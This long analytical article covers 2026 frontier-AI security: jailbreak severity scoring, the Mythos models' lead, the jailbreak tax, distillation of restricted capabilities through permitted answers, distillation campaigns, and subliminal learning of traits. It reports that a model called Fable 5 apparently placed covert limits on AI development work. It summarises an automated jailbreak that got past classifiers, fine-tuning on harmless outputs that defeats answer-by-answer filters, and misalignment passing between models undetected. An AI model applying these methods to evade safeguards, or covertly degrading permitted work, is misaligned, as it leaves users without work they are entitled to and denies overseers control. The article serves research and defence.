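If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak rates CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw would have been serious in December 2021, before any other tool could find it, but would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects it.

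Going by Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, that technique would presumably also rate zero. This is a weakness in the draft, because security researchers often stop once they have shown that a safeguard can fail, and a cautious researcher may deliberately choose a harmless example. If assessors score only what the researcher obtained, they will underrate a technique that could have produced much more. Assessors can raise the level at their discretion, but it would be better to try the technique on a few tasks that weaker models fail before rating it zero.

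A company whose model has been jailbroken also has a reason to favour a low score, so it matters who assesses the jailbreak. After the suspension, Anthropic opened a programme that lets anyone report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* calls the programme unusually open because researchers need not sign a confidentiality agreement and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. However, the programme does not pay researchers, and most other labs exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

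The idea has since spread beyond Anthropic's partners. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Ferreira (2026) reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a rating modelled on CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. It too includes capability gain, along with scope and ease of deployment.

### How far ahead was Mythos?

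Sceptics doubted early on that the Mythos models were far ahead of what outsiders could use. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* reported on 20 May 2026 that many people in cybersecurity had reacted more calmly than governments. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had made an explainer about the danger, replied to the sceptics in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* and put himself at 50/50.

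Epoch AI distinguishes vulnerability discovery, which is finding a weakness in software, from exploit development, which is using a known weakness. An attacker generally needs both.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index of exploit development. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which the public could use, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the models is uncertain, but Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview much better.

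Epoch AI gives two reasons why some earlier comparisons found the two models about equal. Some testers used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners. Others used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum, which is the same problem as with the flaws in Amazon's report.

Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that, according to outside tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos at finding bugs and writing exploits. Even if that is right, GPT-5.5-Cyber did not directly add to what outsiders could do, because only a small group of approved defenders could use it. But OpenAI had trained it mainly to refuse less, so the public GPT-5.5 probably had much of the same skill and just refused more requests.

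The evidence on vulnerability discovery is weaker. The number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities across 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The increase coincided with the release of Mythos Preview, but also with a surge in spending on the search for vulnerabilities, since Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to it. Older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

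Evidence from curl, a heavily audited data-transfer library, supports that suspicion. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview then found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had. However, curl is only one codebase, and an unusually clean one.

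On this evidence, restricting Mythos did more to limit exploit development than vulnerability discovery. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 make roughly the same distinction, blocking automatic exploit generation but allowing some vulnerability finding.

### Can small open models do the same?

The strongest challenge to the restriction came from AISLE, a security start-up. According to Epoch AI, AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, foxphilip describes the broader view that small open models can do similar things "with the right setup". If so, restricting Mythos would do little to stop others from finding vulnerabilities, because anyone can run such models privately and in large numbers.

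But recognising a known flaw is easier than finding an unknown one, mainly because of false alarms. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of which is flawed. A small model flags the flawed function 90% of the time, but it also flags 10% of the sound ones. It looks excellent when tested on the flawed function alone, but running it on the whole program produces about 1,000 false alarms, and someone has to check each one. A model with the same 90% detection rate that flags only 0.1% of sound functions produces about 10.

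These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is mostly that it reports fewer false positives and better judges which flaws are serious. Its skill at writing exploits helps, since a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. The right setup around a small model could also do some of this checking. A fair test would give each model the same unseen codebases and budget, and count confirmed flaws per hour of human work.

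### How long a lead lasts

A restriction protects a model's lead over other models, and that lead shrinks as the others improve. Among closed models, catching up can take only weeks, as it did when Opus 5.5 caught up with the restricted Mythos 5.1 in September.

Open-weight models matter more in the long run, because their users can remove trained refusals and don't have to run a classifier. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of them was about three months behind the best public closed models overall. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026.

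If that lag applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, an open-weight model would match it in October or November. This is a rough estimate, and open models may take longer because Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead when it appeared.

Progress in open models means that a restriction of this kind gives defenders time, but a provider should not count on it as a permanent barrier. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that this progress has made the whole dispute moot. That goes too far if defenders use the delay well, because six months is enough to find and repair many flaws before attackers have an equally good tool.

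### What a jailbreak costs the model

These comparisons mostly use models at their normal strength. An attacker may first have to jailbreak the cheaper model, which can make its answers worse. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured how much performance five of Anthropic's models lose when jailbroken. They applied 28 jailbreaks to questions from five benchmarks, tried ten ways of prompting each time, and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal performance, while Opus 4.6, set to think as long as possible, lost 7.7%.

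Jailbreaking lowered Haiku 4.5's score by 20.4 percentage points and Opus 4.6's by 7.1, which widened the gap between them by about 13 points. A cheaper model from the same family is therefore a worse substitute for a restricted model than its scores without a jailbreak suggest, at least when the attacker has to break its safeguards first.

How much performance a model loses depends heavily on the jailbreak. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks disguised the text with a cipher, which weak models often failed to decode. The other kinds reduced performance much less on every model above Haiku 4.5. One automated attack got past Anthropic's deployed biology classifiers at least 92% of the time and reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%.

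The benchmarks were also multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology, so the percentages may not apply to hacking. The jailbreaks generally lowered performance more on tasks that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, some of the jailbreaks lowered the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by an average of 40%. Long cyberattacks are more like that task than a biology quiz, so even a strong model might lose much of its skill at them when jailbroken.

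The jailbreak tax doesn't apply to cheap models that answer the request without a jailbreak, or to open-weight models whose refusals somebody has already trained away, so their normal scores are the right ones to compare with the restricted model's. The small loss for Opus 4.6 is also a problem for providers that put a highly capable model on general sale behind safeguards, because an attacker who gets past them may obtain nearly everything the model can do. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on a jailbreak making a frontier model less capable.

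## Can a restricted capability be copied through permitted answers?

Someone may be able to obtain a withheld skill without jailbreaking the model that has it. They can ask that model any number of harmless questions and use the answers to train an open-weight model that refuses nothing. If the open-weight model learns enough of the skill, it can attempt the harmful task itself, and the original model's provider never sees a harmful request.

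Safety classifiers are poorly suited to stopping a student model from copying a restricted capability through permitted answers. They check whether an exchange would help someone do harm, but the student learns the skill from thousands of exchanges. Similarly, a censor checking German cookery books and railway timetables for threats would correctly approve every page, yet a person could learn German from them and then write a threatening letter.

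### Training on permitted answers

In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) tested this on tasks related to chemical weapons. They used four open-weight models, modified never to refuse, that would attempt any task but lacked the knowledge to do it well. The teacher, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had more knowledge but also had safeguards against such requests. The researchers trained the open models on the teacher's answers to about 5,000 harmless chemistry questions, leaving out any that concerned dangerous substances. They scored each model on eight harmful tasks before and after the training.

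Their main measure is how much of the gap between the open model and the frontier model the training closed:

recovered share = (score after − score before) ÷ (frontier score − score before)

The frontier score is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the same tasks when jailbroken. Suppose an open model scores 30 before training and 42 after, and the frontier model scores 60. The recovered share is (42 − 30) ÷ (60 − 30) = 40%, and the open model is still 18 points behind.

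The recovered share ranged from 24.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the four models, to 38.8% for Llama 3.3 70B. Most of this seems to come from the teacher, since the open models gained little or got worse when trained on a similar amount of text from chemistry textbooks or on their own answers. The textbook comparison is imperfect because textbooks aren't written as questions and answers, but the models' own answers had the same form as Claude's. The researchers also controlled the length of the answers, since longer answers tend to score better.

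A stronger teacher helped considerably. Llama 3.3 70B recovered 71.1% of the gap when it learned from Claude 4 Opus, and the share rose with each successive model the researchers tried from Anthropic and from OpenAI. The 71.1% still uses the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the frontier, so it shows the student getting close to the previous generation of frontier models, not the current one. In the invented example, suppose a new teacher scores 80 and lifts the student from 30 to 51. The student has then recovered 21 ÷ 30 = 70% of the gap to the old frontier, but only 21 ÷ 50 = 42% of the gap to its own teacher.

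More data also helped. On some tasks the student kept improving up to 10,000 training examples, but on others it stopped improving after about 500.

### What the score can't show

An AI judge scored the instructions the models wrote, and nobody carried them out. The judge compared each answer with reference answers on the main parts of the task, checking accuracy, detail and whether the steps made sense together. Scores ran from 0 to 8, with 4 meaning the answer was as good as the references.

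Kaunismaa and colleagues checked the judge in two ways. Human experts compared 120 pairs of answers to four of the eight tasks, and the judge agreed with their preference 88% of the time, compared with 72% for a rule that always picks the longer answer. The researchers also had another model insert realistic mistakes into good answers. The judge marked answers down for only 50.9% of these mistakes.

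An older method, which counts technical keywords, caught only 10.5% of the mistakes. It also gave a recovered share of 61.5% for Llama 3.3 70B, instead of 38.8%. The scoring method therefore matters about as much as the choice of teacher, and "about 40%" is best read as a rough estimate.

The missed mistakes matter because one wrong step can make a set of instructions useless. An answer that is 40% closer to the frontier model's on this scale could still fail completely, or it could contain the one correction that makes it work. The recovered share therefore doesn't show how likely somebody is to succeed, or how much the student would help a person who already has a search engine and some training. It does show that the withheld skill can improve without a single harmful example, which undermines any guarantee that depends on filtering answers one at a time.

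### Would stricter filters help?

Safeguards reduced what the student model learned. When Kaunismaa and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it recovered 50.9% of the gap. With harmless answers it recovered 33.7%, so an outsider limited to permitted answers would lose about a third of the gain. But harmless answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus produced a better student than harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

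The researchers then tried a much stricter system, a demonstration model behind an early version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. It refused 99.92% of their harmless chemistry questions, so they could not use those questions to collect training data. They switched to a different set of harmless questions, which the system did answer, and the classifiers provided no measurable protection. Llama recovered 49.0% of the gap, compared with 47.2% when it was trained on answers from the same Claude model without classifiers.

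The effect fades quickly as the permitted answers get further from the dangerous subject, which is better news for providers. Answers about biology or more remote parts of chemistry recovered only 7% to 17% of the gap, compared with 33.7% for the closest field. If this holds generally, a provider could restrict a fairly narrow area around the dangerous subject and leave the rest of science open. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest vetting the customers who need access to that area.

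Anthropic's biology and chemistry restrictions on Fable 5 already resemble this. But when an unvetted user's question is blocked, a fallback Opus model usually answers it instead. Someone trying to distill Fable 5 would therefore get answers from a weaker teacher. This probably offers some protection, given how much the teacher's strength mattered in the experiment, but less than withholding the answer would.

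Hacking ability is likely to be harder to protect from copying than dangerous chemistry. Harmless topics close to dangerous chemistry are a small part of what customers ask about, whereas the harmless topic closest to hacking is ordinary programming. No provider could limit general coding to vetted customers and keep its business. Kaunismaa and colleagues did not test hacking, so it is unknown whether training on harmless code improves a student model's hacking as much as training on harmless chemistry improved their student models' ability in dangerous chemistry.

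A restricted tier is easier to copy this way when it shares weights with a public model. An outsider can train on Mythos 5's answers without an account on the restricted tier, because the same model answers everyone's routine coding questions as Fable 5. However, sharing weights may make only a small difference, because answers from OpenAI's models were also useful for training in the experiment.

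### The distillation campaigns

Companies have been accused of collecting rivals' answers on a far larger scale than any academic experiment. Three American developers reported such collection within two weeks in February 2026. OpenAI warned lawmakers in a memo about DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (2026). Google's threat intelligence group described commercially motivated attempts to clone Gemini but did not say who was behind them, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that one attack on Gemini involved 100,000 queries.

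The most detailed account was Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies:

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of other answers, rewrites of politically sensitive questions |
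| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the total and DeepSeek for less than 1%, though DeepSeek is the best known of the three. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers that ran large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

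Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. It traced accounts in the DeepSeek case to specific researchers, and it caught MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running. MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, which looks much more like deliberate copying than ordinary use. Outsiders can't check this evidence because Anthropic has published its conclusions but not the underlying records.

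The reported numbers then grew. In June Anthropic told lawmakers that Alibaba had used nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*. By September Anthropic was accusing seven China-based laboratories. The radio station 93.5 The Lloyd reported that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. Some of the increase may reflect better detection rather than more copying.

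On 8 September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". At the end of the month OpenAI also publicly accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

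None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February had responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately answer questions about the September advisory, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). But China's foreign ministry called on the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed the country's progress to its own technological strength.

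### Did anyone copy a restricted capability?

The campaigns that Anthropic described in February mostly targeted coding, reasoning and tool use, all of which Anthropic sells to the public. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the companies broke its terms of service and its ban on access from China, but that doesn't show that they obtained a skill Anthropic withholds from ordinary customers.

Ruberry reports that Anthropic considers Z.ai's GLM-5.3 a rival to Claude Mythos in hacking ability, and the agencies say that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. This is what we would expect if ordinary answers could teach a restricted skill. But cyber skill also improves as models get better at coding in general, so Z.ai might have reached this level by other means, and no public evidence distinguishes between the two explanations.

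Distillers have also targeted Anthropic's models with the strongest safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud and surveillance. The only case that involved a Fable or Mythos-class model was a distillation case. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they are weak evidence of how common each kind of misuse is, but a distiller would plausibly have less trouble with Fable's safeguards than a hacker does, because most of what a distiller asks is harmless.

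Anthropic also warns that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. This is true of the models in Kaunismaa and colleagues' experiment, which started without refusals. But a distilled model can acquire its teacher's safeguards, as when one of Angell and colleagues' students began to refuse a jailbreak that its teacher resisted. The larger problem is that the new developer decides which safeguards to keep, and if it publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can decide too.

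### How much does distillation explain?

The three American agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". Anthropic says that the companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. CNAS (2026) argues that distillation lets Chinese developers improve faster than they could alone and saves their scarce computing power, because American data centres generate the training data. CNAS adds that once one Chinese company has a better model, others can learn from that model instead.

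The argument intensified in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused the company of covertly distilling American models, including Fable 5. Many AI experts objected that officials had not justified the claim, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "too early" to tell whether K3 had learned from OpenAI's models (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*).

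The release dates of Fable 5 and K3 make it implausible that Fable 5 accounts for most of what K3 can do, but they don't rule out distillation. Randy Xian, who works at Moonshot, mocked the accusation, arguing that Fable 5 went public on 1 July and K3 came out on 15 July, which would have left 15 days to train a frontier model. But distillation doesn't require training a model from scratch. A company can pretrain its own base model over many months and use a rival's answers only in post-training, near the end. Moonshot also had a little more time than Xian allowed, because Fable 5 first went on sale on 9 June and was available for about three days before its suspension.

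The agencies' advisory also has a problem with dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, months before either American model existed. Even if the agencies meant later versions of R1 and V3, Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, after the period they give. The advisory also lists gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI published that model's weights for anyone to use. These errors and oddities don't disprove the main accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory's details.

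The volume of data is compatible with either side's view. Kaunismaa and colleagues' training set had 9.7 million tokens, or about 1,900 per question. If the exchanges Anthropic counted in February were of similar length, DeepSeek collected under 300 million tokens and MiniMax about 25 billion. Pretraining a frontier model takes trillions of tokens, so these answers could have replaced only a tiny part of that data. But 25 billion tokens would be an enormous amount for post-training, and in the experiment a few thousand answers were enough to noticeably improve a narrow skill. Some of the traffic may not have been training data, since the agencies say MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development.

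Settling the question would require calculating a recovered share for the Chinese models. That calculation needs a version of K3 trained without the American answers, which only Moonshot could produce. On the public evidence, large-scale distillation probably happened, and it probably sped up the companies' work on coding and agents. Nothing published so far is enough to support the claim that distillation is the core of their progress.

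Those making these claims also have interests at stake. Anthropic supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and argues that distillation makes Chinese progress look like proof that those restrictions have failed. Moonshot has an equally strong interest in presenting K3 as its own achievement.

### Defences and what they cost

Providers can try to keep distillers out, recognise them by their behaviour, withhold the most useful parts of the answers or make the answers less effective as training data. Anthropic says it is working on all of these but gives no figures for how well they work.

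Account screening is the simplest defence. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says distillers exploited most often. The stricter checks burden students and small companies, who have the least paperwork to prove who they are. The agencies advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with far more traffic than one person could generate. Screening has to be continuous because resellers replace banned accounts with new ones.

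Distillation classifiers detect patterns across many requests and accounts. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking Claude to act as a careful data analyst. A single such request is unobjectionable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts are hard to explain as normal use. This approach should work better against companies copying a wide range of skills than against someone who wants a single dangerous one. The 5,000 answers in Kaunismaa and colleagues' main experiment amount to about 0.03% of the traffic that Anthropic reported in February, so a detector designed for industrial volumes could easily miss them.

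Providers also withhold the reasoning a model writes before its answer, so a student model trained on the answers has to learn the steps without seeing them. Distillers evidently value this reasoning. Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the steps behind finished answers and that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Withholding it also prevents customers from checking how the model reached a conclusion, and it isn't fully reliable, because researchers have recovered hidden reasoning. It would not have prevented the chemistry result, since the students there learned from ordinary answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has no separate reasoning stage.

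The most contentious defence is to alter the answers. The agencies recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, to make the data less useful for training. Anthropic is developing similar safeguards and says they should not make Claude worse for legitimate customers. This is possible in principle, because a small change repeated in thousands of answers could affect a student model but hardly matter to someone who reads one answer. But the agencies say that distillers test the quality of the data they collect, partly to detect this kind of countermeasure.

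False alarms are a serious problem when a provider alters its answers to suspected distillers. Suppose that 1,000 of a provider's 1 million accounts belong to distillers, and that its detector flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It would flag 900 distillers and 9,990 honest customers, so about eleven of every twelve accounts that got altered answers would belong to honest customers. A customer who is blocked by mistake can at least complain, but one who unknowingly receives slightly worse code may put it into use. Anthropic met this objection in June, when it had to apologise for Fable 5's covert limits on AI development work. Altered answers are easier to justify when the provider has strong evidence about a particular network of accounts than when a classifier has merely flagged them.

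Sharing information between companies is probably more useful than any of these measures alone, because a distiller who spreads requests over several providers may not look suspicious to any one of them. Anthropic says it already shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities, as the agencies recommend.

### Law and policy

The White House first formally accused China of stealing US AI technology in a memo by Kratsios on 23 April 2026. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports his view that distillation lets foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. He conceded that the copies lack the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

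Under the memo, the government planned to share what it knows with American AI companies, help them coordinate and look for ways to hold foreign actors accountable, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Lawfare doubted that these plans would worry China's laboratories. The September advisory was more concrete because it named companies and listed technical measures, but its recommendations are not binding.

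The legal basis for calling distillation theft is uncertain. Kratsios described it as stealing proprietary technology, and a State Department official called it a heist. The experts Shen cites replied that copyright does not protect a model's output. Breaking a provider's terms of service and opening accounts under false identities are clearer wrongs, but an American company would struggle to enforce a contract against a reseller's anonymous customers abroad.

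The US government has stronger powers, such as the export control directive that led to Fable 5's suspension in June. Such a directive would be hard to use against distillation, because harmless answers given to any customer could end up in someone's training data.

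## Can traits pass between related models through harmless-looking data?

The students in Kaunismaa and colleagues' experiment got better at dangerous chemistry by learning from answers about harmless chemistry, so the source of the skill was fairly clear. But a student can also acquire a trait from data with no visible connection to it, such as lists of numbers. Researchers call this subliminal learning. It works best when teacher and student start from the same weights, so a company that distils one of its own models into another is more exposed than a rival copying the model from outside.

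### A preference hidden in numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, demonstrated the effect in five steps:

1. They gave a model a system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation) telling it to love owls. This was the teacher.
2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers, which produced answers such as "285, 574, 384".
3. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the required format.
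4. They trained a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never saw the system prompt.
5. They asked the student about its favourite animal in many different ways.

The student named owls far more often than the original model did. A second student, trained on numbers from the same model without the owl prompt, controlled for the effect of training on numbers. The same increase appeared with other animals and with trees.

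In a later replication, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 10,000 lists from a teacher model told to love wolves. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% with its default system prompt, and in up to 97.9% when the researchers used a ChatGPT system prompt for both training and testing. When the teacher was told to love dolphins instead, the same procedure had no effect with the default prompt.

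Cloud and colleagues found that misalignment can pass between models in the same way as a love of owls. They trained a teacher to write insecure code, which also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Students trained on the teacher's numbers became misaligned, even when the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The same happened with students trained on the teacher's written reasoning about mathematics problems, although the researchers kept only reasoning that was correct and looked harmless. Students of well-behaved teachers did not become misaligned. Neither AI classifiers nor researchers who read the data could reliably detect the traits in it.

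The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different models. Numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen 2.5, and most pairs of different GPT models also showed no effect. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, and Cloud and colleagues think OpenAI probably trained both from the same checkpoint, a saved state of a partly trained model. The peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Nature, 2026), gives the condition for the effect as "the same (or behaviourally matched) base models". "Base model" here means the model that teacher and student both start from, usually a finished assistant in these experiments.

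### Why the shared start matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. If the student starts with the teacher's original weights, one small training step towards the teacher's outputs cannot move the student's weights against the direction in which the teacher's weights changed, whatever the data are about.

A simplified derivation needs only a few lines. Let w be the shared starting weights and d the small change that gave the teacher its trait. For some input x, let f(x, w) be the model's outputs and J a table showing how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. To a good approximation,

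teacher's outputs = f(x, w) + J d

The student still has the weights w, so its outputs differ from the teacher's by J d. Training reduces the squared error:

loss = ½ × ‖student's outputs − teacher's outputs‖²

A training step moves the weights in the direction that reduces this loss fastest. With a small learning rate η, it is

student's step = η Jᵀ J d

To compare this step with the teacher's change, multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the results. This is their inner product, and it is negative only if they point in broadly opposite directions:

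d · (student's step) = η dᵀ Jᵀ J d = η ‖J d‖² ≥ 0

The result is a squared length, so it can't be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's change didn't affect its outputs on x, in which case the student has nothing to learn from them.

In a simple example, a model has two weights, a and b, and outputs a times the first input plus b times the second. The teacher and student both start with a = 1 and b = 1, and the teacher's training raises a by 0.2 and b by 0.1. On the inputs 1 and −1, the teacher now outputs 0.1 and the student outputs 0. One step of training the student to match the teacher's output, with a learning rate of 0.5, raises the student's a by 0.05 and lowers its b by 0.05. This moves b away from the teacher's value, but the inner product of the teacher's and student's weight changes is positive (0.2 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005), so the step as a whole still goes partly in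 the direction of the teacher's change.

The proof fails if the student and teacher start with different parameters. Suppose the student starts with a = 2 and b = 1. Its output is then 1, and it lowers a by 0.45 and raises b by 0.45 to get closer to the teacher's 0.1. The inner product is now −0.045. The student is mostly correcting a difference that existed before the teacher was trained, which has nothing to do with what the teacher learned. Even if the two models gave identical outputs at the start, they could have different tables J, so a change that produces owls in one might produce something else in the other.

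*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem covers only the first step near the shared starting point, while real distillation takes many steps. For longer training, *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) gives the condition that the accumulated push towards the trait must exceed the accumulated noise. The theorem also concerns weights, not behaviour, so it can't be used to predict whether a student will start naming owls.

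Cloud and colleagues showed the effect in a simpler experiment, using a small network that recognises handwritten digits. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes the network as having a second set of outputs that nobody trains for any purpose. The teacher learned to recognise digits with the first set. The student copied only the teacher's second set, on images of random noise, and still learned to recognise digits.

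### How numbers can carry a preference

Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* proposed an early explanation for this effect in language models, which was that some tokens are entangled. Raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of certain numbers, and a student that learns to produce those numbers becomes more likely to produce "owl". But Schrodi and colleagues later found that the effect persisted when they left the entangled tokens out of the training data.

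*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general account. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a model's internal state to push its behaviour in one direction. The paper proposes that a prompt such as "You love cats" works much like a steering vector, slightly shifting everything the model computes, including the numbers it writes. A student trained on those numbers learns the same shift because it helps to predict them. When someone asks the student about animals, the shift makes it say "cat".

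To test this, the researchers measured the average change that the prompt made to the teacher's internal state and the average change that training made to the student's. The two changes became more similar during training. The researchers then kept the prompt but removed the cat direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers. Students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference. Removing the learned direction from a trained student cut its cat-related behaviour by more than half. These results show that the direction helps cause the preference, though the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't explain everything.

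Their account also predicts which traits will pass. Among 16 animals, students tended to learn a preference for those whose vectors strongly affected the untrained model. For four animals, including frogs and giraffes, the vector had no effect on the model's answers, and students didn't learn to prefer them.

Different models represent the same idea differently, which would explain why traits rarely pass between them. A vector from the OLMo model made Qwen's numbers harder to predict. But vectors helped prediction between two models in the OLMo family, one trained to follow instructions and the other to reason at length. The test measured how well a vector predicts text, without training a student model, so it is only indirect evidence that traits pass between models with the same base and different post-training.

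*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* partly disagrees. It reports that students imitate a steering vector if the researchers steered the teacher with one, but not if they prompted the teacher. It agrees that the signal depends more on the particular model than on meaning. Adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made transfer 2.7 times as strong in Gemma and 1.8 times in Llama.

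### Is it an artefact of the training method?

Most of these experiments used LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small add-on to the weights instead of the weights themselves. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and concluded that LoRA was the cause. They also found that the effect was fragile. A student trained with Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that prompt, but in 12.9% without it.

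*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) has since overturned the conclusion about LoRA. With 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with the smallest add-on named cats 87% of the time, while a fully trained student did so only 3% of the time. But with 500,000 different lists, the fully trained student also acquired a strong preference for cats. Repeating a small set of lists many times did not have the same effect.

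They suggest that acquiring the preference is a simple change that helps the model fit all the lists at once. A model that can adjust all its weights can memorise a small data set instead, but memorising becomes harder as the data grow. Companies distil with far more data than these experiments used, so a provider can't assume that training all the weights protects its models. The fragility that Nief and colleagues found is still a problem for testers, who could miss a trait by using the wrong system prompt.

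### Sentiments that cross model families

Ordinary text, like lists of numbers, can look harmless. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to favour a subject, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, and to answer everyday instructions concisely. They removed every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns for that subject or that an AI judge flagged for any sign of the sentiment. The remaining answers included "A software intermediary", in response to a question about APIs.

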